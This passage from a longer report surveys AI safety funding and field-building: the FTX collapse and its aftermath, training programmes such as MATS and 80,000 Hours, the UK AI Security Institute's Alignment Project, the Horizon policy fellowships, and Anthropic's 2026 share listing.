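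Other funders helped, but on a smaller scale than FTX had planned. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees left without FTX money, and SFF offered its speculation grants as quick funding. But Open Philanthropy also paused most new longtermist commitments while it reconsidered its standards, and resumed in January 2023 with higher ones. FTX was one reason. Another was that shares in Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, had fallen steeply in 2022.

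### What shrank and what recovered

Technical AI safety lost less funding than the headlines implied. Only $20 million of the Future Fund's first $132 million went to AI, while $34 million went to the effective altruism movement and $30 million to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes. SFF's annual total rose from $16 million in 2022 to $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024, according to a copy of its homepage kept by Longterm Wiki. The 2023 increase was almost as large as the Future Fund's AI grants up to June 2022. The number of people working on AI safety also continued to grow between 2022 and 2025, according to McAleese's head counts.

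However, the Future Fund had existed for only four months when it published those figures, and it intended to expand. If it had spent $1 billion a year and kept AI's share at 15%, it would have provided $150 million a year for AI. Measured against that amount, the field took until about 2024 or 2025 to regain the growth it had expected. Nobody can know whether the fund would have found enough good projects to spend so much.

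Individuals and small new groups probably suffered most. Almost half of the Future Fund's first 262 grants were below $50,000, and people with grants of that size rarely have savings to cover a missing payment. The Long-Term Future Fund might have supported many of them, but it ran short of money in 2023 and appealed to donors. Zvi reported that in 2021 he struggled to find enough good projects to fund, but in 2024 there were more than twice as many applications and he could not fund all the ones he considered excellent.

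Regranting survived on a far smaller scale. Manifund started a programme in 2023 with around $2 million, whereas the Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for its first test. Few donors revived the plan to create projects that could each absorb hundreds of millions of dollars until Coefficient Giving expanded in 2026. Spending on the effective altruism movement was also harder to defend after its most famous donor had committed fraud.

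The recovery doesn't clearly show how resilient the field was, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy and drew researchers, journalists and governments to AI. Without that interest, the field might have taken longer to recover. But AI safety in 2022 already had at least two other committed funders, Moskovitz and Tallinn. The field would have been in serious trouble if FTX had been its only funder, as it was for many individual grantees.

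### Expected value and the fraud

Critics of longtermism saw FTX as the natural result of reasoning about expected value without limits. Their best evidence is Bankman-Fried's own answer in March 2022, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried added some qualifications but was willing to keep playing, double or nothing. Each round raises the expected value by 2% (2 × 0.51 = 1.02). After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher, but the chance that anything remains is about 0.1%.

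Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at Sam Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023 that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted his utilitarian ethics, which judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare. One interpretation is that he took customers' money because he thought the good he might do with the winnings outweighed the risk to them, and that donors who praised enormous bets had encouraged him.

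Those who defend expected value reply that Bankman-Fried calculated badly. He argued that a philanthropist should take more risks than someone who spends money on himself, because there are always more people to help. But the next dollar does less good once a donor has funded the best projects. Under Karnofsky's rough rule that ten times the money does only twice as much good, doubling a fortune increases the good it can do by about 23%. A 51% chance of doing 1.23 times as much good is worth only 0.63 times the original amount, so accepting the bet would destroy more than a third of the expected good. A fair calculation would also have included the customers' losses, the probability of being caught and the damage to every cause he supported.

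That reply is correct about the arithmetic, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Someone who trusts only their own calculation can leave out whatever is inconvenient, and a firm rule against using customers' deposits would have prevented the harm whatever the result of the calculation. Many longtermists already accepted such rules. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, rejects harming people for the sake of a better long-term outcome. Karnofsky had warned that September about the dangers of trying to maximise anything. The fraud contradicted what leading longtermists had written, but their warnings did little to protect against a donor who ignored them.

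The other explanation is that FTX was an ordinary fraud. John Ray, who took over the company during the bankruptcy and had earlier managed Enron after its collapse, called it old-fashioned embezzlement. FTX had hardly any reliable financial records and no independent board that could restrain its founder. Professional investors had put nearly $2 billion into the business and missed the problem too. People commit this kind of fraud without any theory about future generations, so it is hard to attribute the crime to longtermism.

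The two explanations are compatible, since a belief in huge bets could have given Bankman-Fried a motive and weak controls could have given him the opportunity. A jury convicted him in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. Most customers later recovered at least what their accounts had been worth in dollars on the day of the bankruptcy, partly because FTX's managers sold its stake in Anthropic. The judge had already rejected the idea that repaying customers would excuse him, comparing him to a thief who gambles with stolen money in Las Vegas and wins.

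The episode is weak evidence against funding AI safety, because donors can risk their own money on work with a high chance of failure without risking anyone else's. It is more relevant to how the community chose its donors. Several of Bankman-Fried's early colleagues left Alameda in 2018 after disputes over his management, and some warned prominent effective altruists about his conduct and poor record-keeping. These warnings would not have revealed the later theft of deposits, but they were a good reason to ask for independent accounts before charities built their budgets on his promises.

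## Career advice and training programmes

A large budget for AI safety research is of little use without qualified researchers, and for years there were very few. Donors therefore also fund organisations that persuade people to work on AI safety and train them. A typical recruit discovers the subject through a student group or an online course, gets career advice, works under a mentor in a short fellowship and then looks for a job.

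### Student groups and online courses

Donors spend heavily even on the first stage of AI safety training, such as university reading groups. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports such groups, announced in September 2026 that it had raised $50 million to find and train people, according to the EA Forum's index *Building the field of AI safety*.

BlueDot Impact, which offers online courses, started in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge. It says it has trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million, and it plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. An early course run by its founders cost £440 per student. Only 18 of the 342 people they accepted already worked on AI safety, so the course mostly reached newcomers.

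BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a course for people who know the basics of how developers train language models. Graduates can apply for a "Project Sprint", in which they produce a first piece of research with an expert's help. BlueDot also makes small grants and helps some graduates start organisations. ML4Good runs camps of about nine days for some 20 people at a time. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course.

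### 80,000 Hours

William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011. The name refers to the number of hours in a 40-year career, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year. The organisation publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board and gives free individual advice.

80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by much the same criteria as Open Philanthropy used: importance, neglectedness and tractability. It also asks readers to consider their personal fit. By this reasoning, if extra work on AI safety does three times as much good as extra work on pandemics, someone who would be five times as productive in biology as in AI safety should still choose pandemics.

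In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to AGI safe. It thought companies might plausibly develop AGI within a decade, and the version on the EA Forum gave the date as 2030. Articles on other causes would stay online, but about 80% of new podcasts and other content would deal with AGI, according to *80,000 Hours pivots to AI*. The post complained that the organisation had not consulted the community first. According to its own review of the period, 80,000 Hours also became independent that month from Effective Ventures, the charity that had to repay FTX's donations.

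A more serious objection was that 80,000 Hours had been set up to compare problems and had apparently finished doing so. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people and organisations always need some intermediate goal on the way to doing the most good. That is true, but the choice of goal depends on a forecast that may be wrong. A forum user called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours should promise in advance to return to a broader focus if AI investment or benchmark results fell short of stated levels by 2030. Such a promise would be useful because, without it, the organisation could always treat a late arrival of AGI as a short delay. Meanwhile, Priya can expect more help finding a role in AI safety than deciding whether to work on it.

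### The MATS fellowship

MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest programme so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. According to MATS, the programme lasted 12 weeks, and each fellow received $15,000, another $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals. Some fellows can continue their projects for six months or more. In autumn 2026 MATS started running three programmes a year instead of two.

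Applicants for MATS's winter 2027 programme wrote short essays and took a 20-minute reasoning test, and many technical applicants also took a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. According to an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 selection, about 2,200 people applied and 120 received offers, an admission rate of 5.5%, and a language model removed the weakest applications at the first stage. In an earlier forum comment, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, had put the admission rate at about 15%.

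Transformer reported that applications had grown roughly twentyfold in three years and that MATS was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, by a member of MATS's leadership, gives a growth rate of 1.8-fold a year, or about sixfold over three years. The figures may cover different years or count applications differently. By either figure, applications have grown much faster than the number of places.

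### Growing the field before choosing the research

In response to uncertainty about the route to AGI, Karnofsky argued in 2016 that people can move to the right problems once the route becomes clearer. Training programmes rely on the same idea.

Toby Ord gave the fullest version of this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He wrote that people are "nearsighted with respect to time", meaning they see distant threats poorly. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might then learn that another danger was more important, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. All else being equal, it is better to research a specific risk later, when people know more.

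However, some work is more valuable early. Setting a better direction helps more if the field hasn't yet gone far in the wrong one. A person who improves their skills early can use them for longer, and a new recruit can bring in others. Ord roughly guessed that an extra hour of movement-building might produce a hundred extra hours of work later. He also guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He advised building up money, influence and supporters first, and moving towards direct work as the threat came closer.

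Suppose a field starts with 100 people, all of whom do research and none of whom recruit. If a quarter of the people recruited full-time instead, and each brought in one newcomer a year, the field would grow by 25% a year. The essay from MATS's leadership gives the same rate for the growth in research staff.

| Years until the threat arrives | People in the growing field by then | Total research if nobody recruits | Total research if a quarter recruit |
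|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 100 person-years | 75 person-years |
| 3 | 195 | 300 | 286 |
| 5 | 305 | 500 | 616 |
| 15 | 2,842 | 1,500 | 8,227 |

The growing field triples in size in five years and becomes 28 times as large in fifteen. From the fourth year onwards, it has done more research in total than a field where everyone does research. But if newcomers need two years of training before they can do research or recruit others, its total is higher only from the seventh year. In that case, with five years left, it would be better for everyone to do research.

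The example also assumes that recruiting never gets harder, but Ord expected growth to level off once the most interested people had joined. He warned that fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

He also gave some reasons to do direct research early. Some problems need a long series of steps that extra people can't speed up, which was the Singularity Institute's reason for starting decades ahead. Early research can also attract academics and show whether a risk is credible. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the essay added that a movement needs real research to gather around, because people who only talk about research tend to attract others who like talking.

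Another reason, which Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out to Ord, is that the threat may arrive sooner than expected. In the growing field above, one extra year of research adds 0.16% to the total if the threat arrives in five years, but only 0.012% if it arrives in fifteen. If the first discoveries are the easiest, the extra year is worth much more when the threat arrives early, so some people should prepare for an early arrival even if it is unlikely.

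### Whether the balance has already changed

Ord relied on an FHI survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That left more than 25 years, enough time for a field growing at 25% a year to become over 250 times as large. Many forecasters now expect AGI in much less than 25 years, so by Ord's reasoning the field should be moving from recruitment to direct work.

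In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argued for more recruitment and training. She thought many of the people being hired by organisations such as Redwood Research and METR could do more good by starting or joining groups that train others. One commenter, who expected AI to overtake top human experts in 2028, would already have started to give introductory training a lower priority. Another replied that people in AI safety have most of their impact outside their research, and that newcomers no longer need five years of experience because AI tools can fill gaps in their knowledge.

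The reply is more convincing for policy and communications than for technical research, because if AI tools allow a beginner to do useful experiments, they may soon do them without the beginner. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and found that organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Interviewees also reported that experienced engineers got more from AI tools, because juniors often accepted badly designed code.

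Ord argued in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how the community as a whole divides its work. If AGI might arrive in three years or in twenty, some training is still worthwhile. It is hard to say how much, because that depends on how likely each date is, which forecasters still dispute.

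### Where the alumni go

Most published counts suggest that about four-fifths of fellows stay in the field.

| Count | People covered | Share working in AI safety | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni, a 46% response | 78% | Alumni's own answers |
| MATS notice for its ninth programme | Alumni from before 2025 | 80% | MATS |
| MATS website, 2026 | Alumni from before 2026 | 75% | MATS, which gives no method |
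| Christopher Clay's count | 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes | About 80% | LinkedIn profiles |

The 2024 survey in *MATS alumni impact analysis* is hard to interpret because its response rate was low. About 56 of roughly 157 alumni, or 78% of those who responded, said they worked on alignment. The true share would be 36% if all the nonrespondents had left the field and 90% if they had all stayed. The 78% also includes 29% who were doing independent research, some of whom may have had secure grants while others were between jobs.

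In its notice, MATS said that more than 200 of its alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British AI Security Institute, Redwood, METR and similar employers. It also said that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded safety organisations or start-ups that were still active, such as Apollo Research.

Clay's count in *Where do AI safety fellows go?* is the only one in the table from outside MATS. Most of the people he classed as working in AI safety were at nonprofits. But he estimated that the LinkedIn profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship. He also made the classification quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment, and included people still on a programme. He called the result "directional rather than conclusional". One fellow in nine went on to another fellowship, which may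 mean that a single programme often isn't enough to get a job.

### What would have happened without the programmes

None of these figures is compared with a control group. MATS selects people who are talented and interested in AI safety, and many would probably have entered the field without it. Kidd says MATS tries to speed up careers more than to convert people to the cause, so he would not count every graduate as an extra researcher.

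Suppose 75 of a programme's 100 fellows enter the field. Without the programme, 60 of them would have entered a year later and the other 15 would never have entered. Over five years, the programme adds 15 × 5 + 60 × 1 = 135 person-years of work. Crediting it with all of its graduates' work would give 75 × 5 = 375 person-years, nearly three times as much.

Alumni report large effects. One wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS", and a single organisation of that kind could justify many fellowships. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific field-building project as one of the main influences on their career. This suggests that public excitement about ChatGPT doesn't fully explain the field's growth. However, the survey covered people who had already entered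 the field, and Coefficient Giving funds many of the projects they named.

Another MATS survey, from 2025, asked alumni how the programme had helped them. According to the unsigned analysis, 32 chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three may partly help fellows win jobs that someone else would have got. They still have some value if they help employers choose better people, but a programme that mostly sorts applicants adds less to the field than one that teaches them.

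MATS could test this better than most programmes. Its summer 2026 selection gave many applicants numerical scores, so it could follow those just above and just below the cut-off for several years. Because the two groups should be nearly equal in ability, a large difference in their later work would be good evidence that the fellowship itself had helped.

### Too many recruits, too few managers and mentors

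Critics joke that field-building resembles a pyramid scheme, since one person can double their impact by recruiting another, but if everyone recruits, nobody does research. The comparison is unfair to a field where only a minority recruit, as in the 25% example. It applies better to Bergal's advice, because the staff she hoped would move into training are the ones who could do or supervise the research.

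*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that researchers in the field get more status and pay than people who start organisations, so talented founders and managers go elsewhere. Its author disclosed a conflict of interest as a field-builder. But the 23 interviews support part of the argument, since employers wanted more people who could manage projects or explain technical work to governments. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for founders and field-builders. Other fellowships place people directly in government.

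The shortage of mentors may be harder to solve. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend may hire only people who need little supervision. They also rely heavily on references from researchers they trust, which favours people who already belong to the community. Applications to mentor at MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications from fellows, but some applicants may not mentor well. Applications from fellows are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. If both rates lasted for three years, the number of research jobs per applicant would fall by about two-thirds.

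In 2023 MATS called this a real concern, along with the risk that too many inexperienced newcomers would lower the quality of debate. It responded that some alumni projects were attracting money and hiring people themselves. *AI safety undervalues founders* adds that funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply. This protects the quality of research but means turning more people away.

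### Graduates who strengthen AI companies

A programme meant to reduce the danger from AI can also train people who make AI more powerful. In MATS's 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. Clay later estimated that about 30 of his 647 fellows (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

Defenders reply that one more researcher makes a bigger difference to safety than to capabilities because the safety field is smaller. If 20,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that sends 80 graduates into safety and ten into capabilities expands the safety field by 8% and the capabilities field by 0.05%.

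The reply is reasonable if those ten have ordinary jobs, but a few exceptional researchers could do far more harm than average. It also assumes that everyone in a safety job makes AI safer, but safety research can also improve a company's products, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. But if people who care about catastrophe refused to work at the companies, people less interested in preventing it would do the same jobs. The published figures record job titles and employers but not what the work achieved, so they can't settle this.

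### Rejected applicants

MATS turned away more than 2,000 people in the summer 2026 round. If each had spent three hours on the application, they would have spent about three years of full-time work in total. People lose more when they leave a job or a degree to prepare for a career in AI safety and then can't find work in the field.

Donors who practise hits-based giving can accept many failures, but each applicant has only one career. Suppose a recruiter persuades 20 people to give up a year, and one of them becomes an outstanding researcher. That may be an excellent result for the field, although the other 19 have lost a year's progress in another profession. Organisations that tell young people the problem is urgent therefore also have a duty to tell them how likely they are to succeed.

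Kidd called it "deeply unfortunate" that rejection puts people off the subject, though he thought the calls for urgency were justified. He pointed out that someone rejected by Harvard or Google can go to another good university or company, while AI safety has few other places to apply. He put the whole field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which used a narrower count, found 1,100. Kidd thought many rejected applicants would do best to take a doctorate in computer science or an ordinary technology job.

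This is good advice for Priya, whose programming skills are useful almost anywhere, but less so for someone who has spent two years studying AI policy. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts some after many attempts, which is reassuring but may keep others trying for too long. Kidd liked the idea of publishing application statistics, which would cost little. He also considered giving rejected applicants individual advice, but said it would be very expensive.

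## Government institutes and policy fellowships

Before 2023, a few private donors paid for most research outside the AI companies on catastrophic risks from AI. The British government then set up a team to test advanced models, and later began to fund alignment research at universities and nonprofits. In the United States, donors paid the salaries of AI specialists who worked inside government offices. People in AI safety can take the governments' interest as a sign that the early donors were right, but critics say the donors paid for that interest.

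### From taskforce to institute

The British team started as a taskforce in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with £100 million in initial funding. When its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI (the most capable models). Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of such experience combined. It had just added "frontier" to its name because it wanted to focus on the risks of these models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

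In November 2023 the government hosted the first global summit on AI safety, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Within a few months, the institute had begun testing models for dangerous abilities before their release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and had made Jade Leung, who had worked in FHI's AI governance team, its chief technology officer.

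The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute describes its job as finding out what frontier AI means for national security, the economy and public safety. It had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and now has over 100 technical staff. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The new name fits the traditional duties of a state better than the old one, but the institute kept working on alignment and launched a fund for it five months after the renaming.

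Nobody outside the government can say what share of the early staff came from organisations with longtermist funding, because the taskforce named five former employers without giving numbers for each. Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI had received grants from longtermist donors. The other two employers were DeepMind and Microsoft. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists nine partner organisations, at least four of which had longtermist funding: Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation RAND and ARC Evals, which later became METR. The rest included commercial firms such as Faculty and Trail of Bits.

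The taskforce did not want AI companies "marking their own homework". In 2023 few people outside the companies knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and donors had been employing many of those who did.

The institute's budget is £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, according to DSIT. This makes the British government a large funder by the field's standards, though not the largest. At recent exchange rates, £60 million is about $80 million, half of what Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution in a single grant.

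### The Alignment Project

The institute supports outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. By February 2026 the British fund had grown to more than £27 million.

The first round of alignment grants drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of applications. The recipients work in eight countries, in fields including mathematics, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million.

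Only part of the money comes from governments. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the Australian government's AI safety institute and two British research agencies among the partners, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

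OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the gift partly by uncertainty about the path to AGI. The company thinks progress may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, so it wants some alignment research to stay useful if today's leading methods work less well than expected on larger systems. OpenAI's own researchers concentrate on work that needs its models and a lot of computing, so it looks to outsiders for more theoretical and exploratory ideas. It also had self-interested reasons for the grant, since giving to a government fund is good publicity. OpenAI says it had no influence over which projects the institute chose, although Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, sits on the fund's advisory board.

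A fund can protect itself better by choosing grants that rest on different assumptions, much as an investor buys shares in several industries. More grants give little protection if they all rest on one assumption, as the earlier example of 20 grants showed.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a fund makes 20 grants. Some support research that would apply to AGI built with today's methods, and the rest support research that would apply to AGI built another way. Each grant has a 10% chance of producing a useful technique if AGI is the type its research applies to, and no chance otherwise. The table gives the probability of at least one useful technique.

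| Portfolio | If today's methods have a 60% chance of leading to AGI | If they have a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 grants suit today's methods | 53% | 79% |
| 12 suit today's methods, 8 suit something else | 66% | 70% |

In the 60% case, the mixed portfolio produces slightly fewer useful techniques on average (1.04 instead of 1.2), but it is less likely to produce none. The mixed portfolio makes sense for a funder that is unsure about the route and cares much more about the first success than the second. A funder that is 90% confident in today's methods should mostly back them.

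The institute's three showcase projects differ in how much they assume about future AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a way of training neural networks whose results follow a known probability distribution, which would make them easier to predict. Their work will be less useful if developers abandon today's kind of network. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study incentives and information, including how designers might shape a system's behaviour by deciding what it remembers. Their work assumes little about how the system works inside. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a "Scientist AI" in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checker has as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception. This design differs from present systems, and the project will matter most if developers can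 be persuaded to use it.

The institute's call for applications invited people from fields where alignment had never been considered. Newcomers bring ideas that a panel of insiders might miss, but they may also solve elegant problems that are irrelevant to alignment. The institute tries to prevent this by offering projects the help of its own alignment researchers. Continuity is a greater difficulty, because an economist who has spent one year on alignment can easily return to economics. DSIT announced in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but by August the institute had closed applications, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely.

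### The Horizon fellowships

The American programme began inside Open Philanthropy. In January 2022, it recommended $2,869,940 for a first group of 15 fellows in AI and biosecurity policy, or about $191,000 each, including the programme's running costs. Five fellows went to government offices, including Senator Martin Heinrich's, and ten to think tanks and other nonprofits.

Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch the Georgetown security centre, ran the project and then turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he described meeting people at Georgetown who understood AI but knew nothing about policy. He said hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy experts and teach them the basics of AI. Horizon gives technical people about ten weeks of part-time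 training in how Washington works. Fellows and host offices then interview each other, and if both agree, Horizon pays for a full-time placement of one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000, far less than AI companies pay.

Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page on a fundraising website. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage giving accounts for individual donors and do not have to name them in the filings, so the public cannot tell who provided nearly half of the money. Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government funding.

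### The charge that donors bought influence

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises an October 2023 Politico investigation, which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics thought these advisers would direct Congress towards speculative long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic made the arrangement look worse.

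Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) made a similar charge in Britain. It reported that David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders, and that Paul Christiano, an adviser, had ties to Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. But the article also found industry ties. DeepMind's founders had invested in a company co-founded by another adviser, Matt Clifford, and Google had given millions to Bengio's institute in Montreal. The taskforce had promised that appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy, but DSIT did not answer when Byline Times asked what that meant in practice.

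The American fellowships were legal. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work temporarily in government, and scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since the 1970s. Open Philanthropy's grant page names all 15 members of the first group and their hosts, so Lazzaro's word "covertly" suggests more secrecy than there was. But few voters check a foundation's website to find out who pays a senator's adviser. The fellowships were also small compared with corporate lobbying. Five technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of the first fellowship class. But comparing spending understates the fellows' access, because they already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

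Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had let him run the project independently. He said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses donors who want a particular policy outcome. Fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and some fellows have studied the fairness of AI tools or helped to distribute free COVID tests. He added that former employees of AI companies can be among those companies' harshest critics.

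These are good answers to the claim that donors gave fellows instructions, but they don't rule out influence through selection. If a programme mostly attracts people who already fear an AI catastrophe, nobody has to tell them what to say. Horizon advertises on effective altruism's opportunities board, but also through universities such as Rutgers, and its published criteria do not mention views on risk. The best test would be to compare offices that asked for a fellow and got one with offices that asked and found no match. If only the first group shifted towards catastrophic risk, the critics would have a strong case. Without such a comparison, Politico's findings show that the fellows had access, but not that they changed any law.

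### The dispute after 2023

After Donald Trump returned to the presidency, people close to his administration argued that the AI safety network was frightening the country into too much regulation. By 2026 this was the loudest American complaint about the network. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to capture its regulators. A few months earlier, the administration had removed the word "safety" from the name of the American government's AI institute.

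The two complaints could both be true, since a network could promote licences for the largest models while neglecting hiring software that discriminates against women. Still, the complaints cast doubt on the simpler explanation that fellows were there to protect AI companies, because companies that want to avoid regulation have found the same network to be an obstacle.

Horizon has survived the change of government. *2026 Horizon Fellowship* lists separate tracks for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. A notice for the programme on a Rutgers jobs board gives salaries of $78,000 to more than $190,000 and includes the White House and the Department of War among past hosts. This suggests that officials find the fellows useful whatever they think of the donors, though officials also have reason to welcome staff they don't have to pay.

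### Why governments say they act

Governments seldom give longtermist reasons for acting on AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, came closest in October 2023, when he spoke of humanity losing control of a superintelligence and possibly going extinct. But he argued for action from the state's duty to protect its people, and The Spectator Australia's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) also lists chemical weapons, disinformation and child sexual abuse among the dangers he named. His argument was precautionary and did not depend on giving weight to people born in a thousand years.

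Later ministers have talked more about public trust. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and said alignment research would help remove it. On this view, safety research helps AI spread faster, which many longtermists would not want. The institute's funding is also part of an industrial policy that promotes AI. Its £240 million for the four years to 2029/30 comes from £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The plan also pays for far more public computing capacity and a new unit for British AI.

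People with such different aims can work together partly because "safety" is vague. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls it a "boundary object", a term that several groups can share without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used the word for protection against harms such as discrimination, while a 2024 Californian bill used it for the prevention of mass casualties. This vagueness can also hide whose aims have prevailed. At the British summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, objected to the narrow focus on extinction, asking whether a deepfake used by an abusive partner was not "existential" for the woman it threatened.

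### Independent support or a product of the spending

Government interest is good evidence for the donors' judgement only if governments would have been less interested had the donors been wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer is initially 50% confident that the risk is serious, and that governments would fund safety work with 80% probability if it is serious and 20% if it isn't. Learning that governments have funded the work should raise the observer's confidence to 80%, since 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. But if persuasion by donors raises the probability of funding when the risk isn't serious from 20% to 60%, the observer's confidence should rise only to 57%, since 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

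For 2023, the lower figure is probably more accurate. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reports that Sunak announced the summit in June, after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence letter about the risk of extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety, which had longtermist funding, organised the letter. Donors had also supported several of the organisations that then helped the taskforce design its tests. However, donors did not create ChatGPT, which had alarmed politicians on its own, and they did not pay Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton to change their minds about the danger.

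Later decisions are better evidence. A Labour government that had not founded the institute kept it and gave it a four-year budget after officials had seen its test results for themselves. Intelligence officials, who have their own ways of judging threats, had been on the advisory board since 2023. But some of the staff who interpret the tests come from the donors' network, so the government's support is not fully independent.

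These governments have also endorsed narrower claims than the donors believe. Ordinary security concerns are enough to justify spending £60 million a year on testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A government that accepted Carlsmith's initial estimate of a 5% chance of permanent human disempowerment would be unlikely to keep its planned spending flat from 2026 to 2029.

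## Donations from the owners and staff of AI companies

The British government plans a flat budget for AI safety, but private donations could grow a lot because owners and employees of AI companies have promised to give away a large part of their shares. These donors are getting rich from the technology that people in AI safety want to control, so the field's income may come to depend on the success of the companies it is supposed to scrutinise.

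### Anthropic's listing and pledges

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised $93.5 billion, more than any company before it, at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and Anthropic was briefly worth over $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). On 24 November, the fourth day of trading, they closed at $81.91 (Ali, 2026, *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session*).

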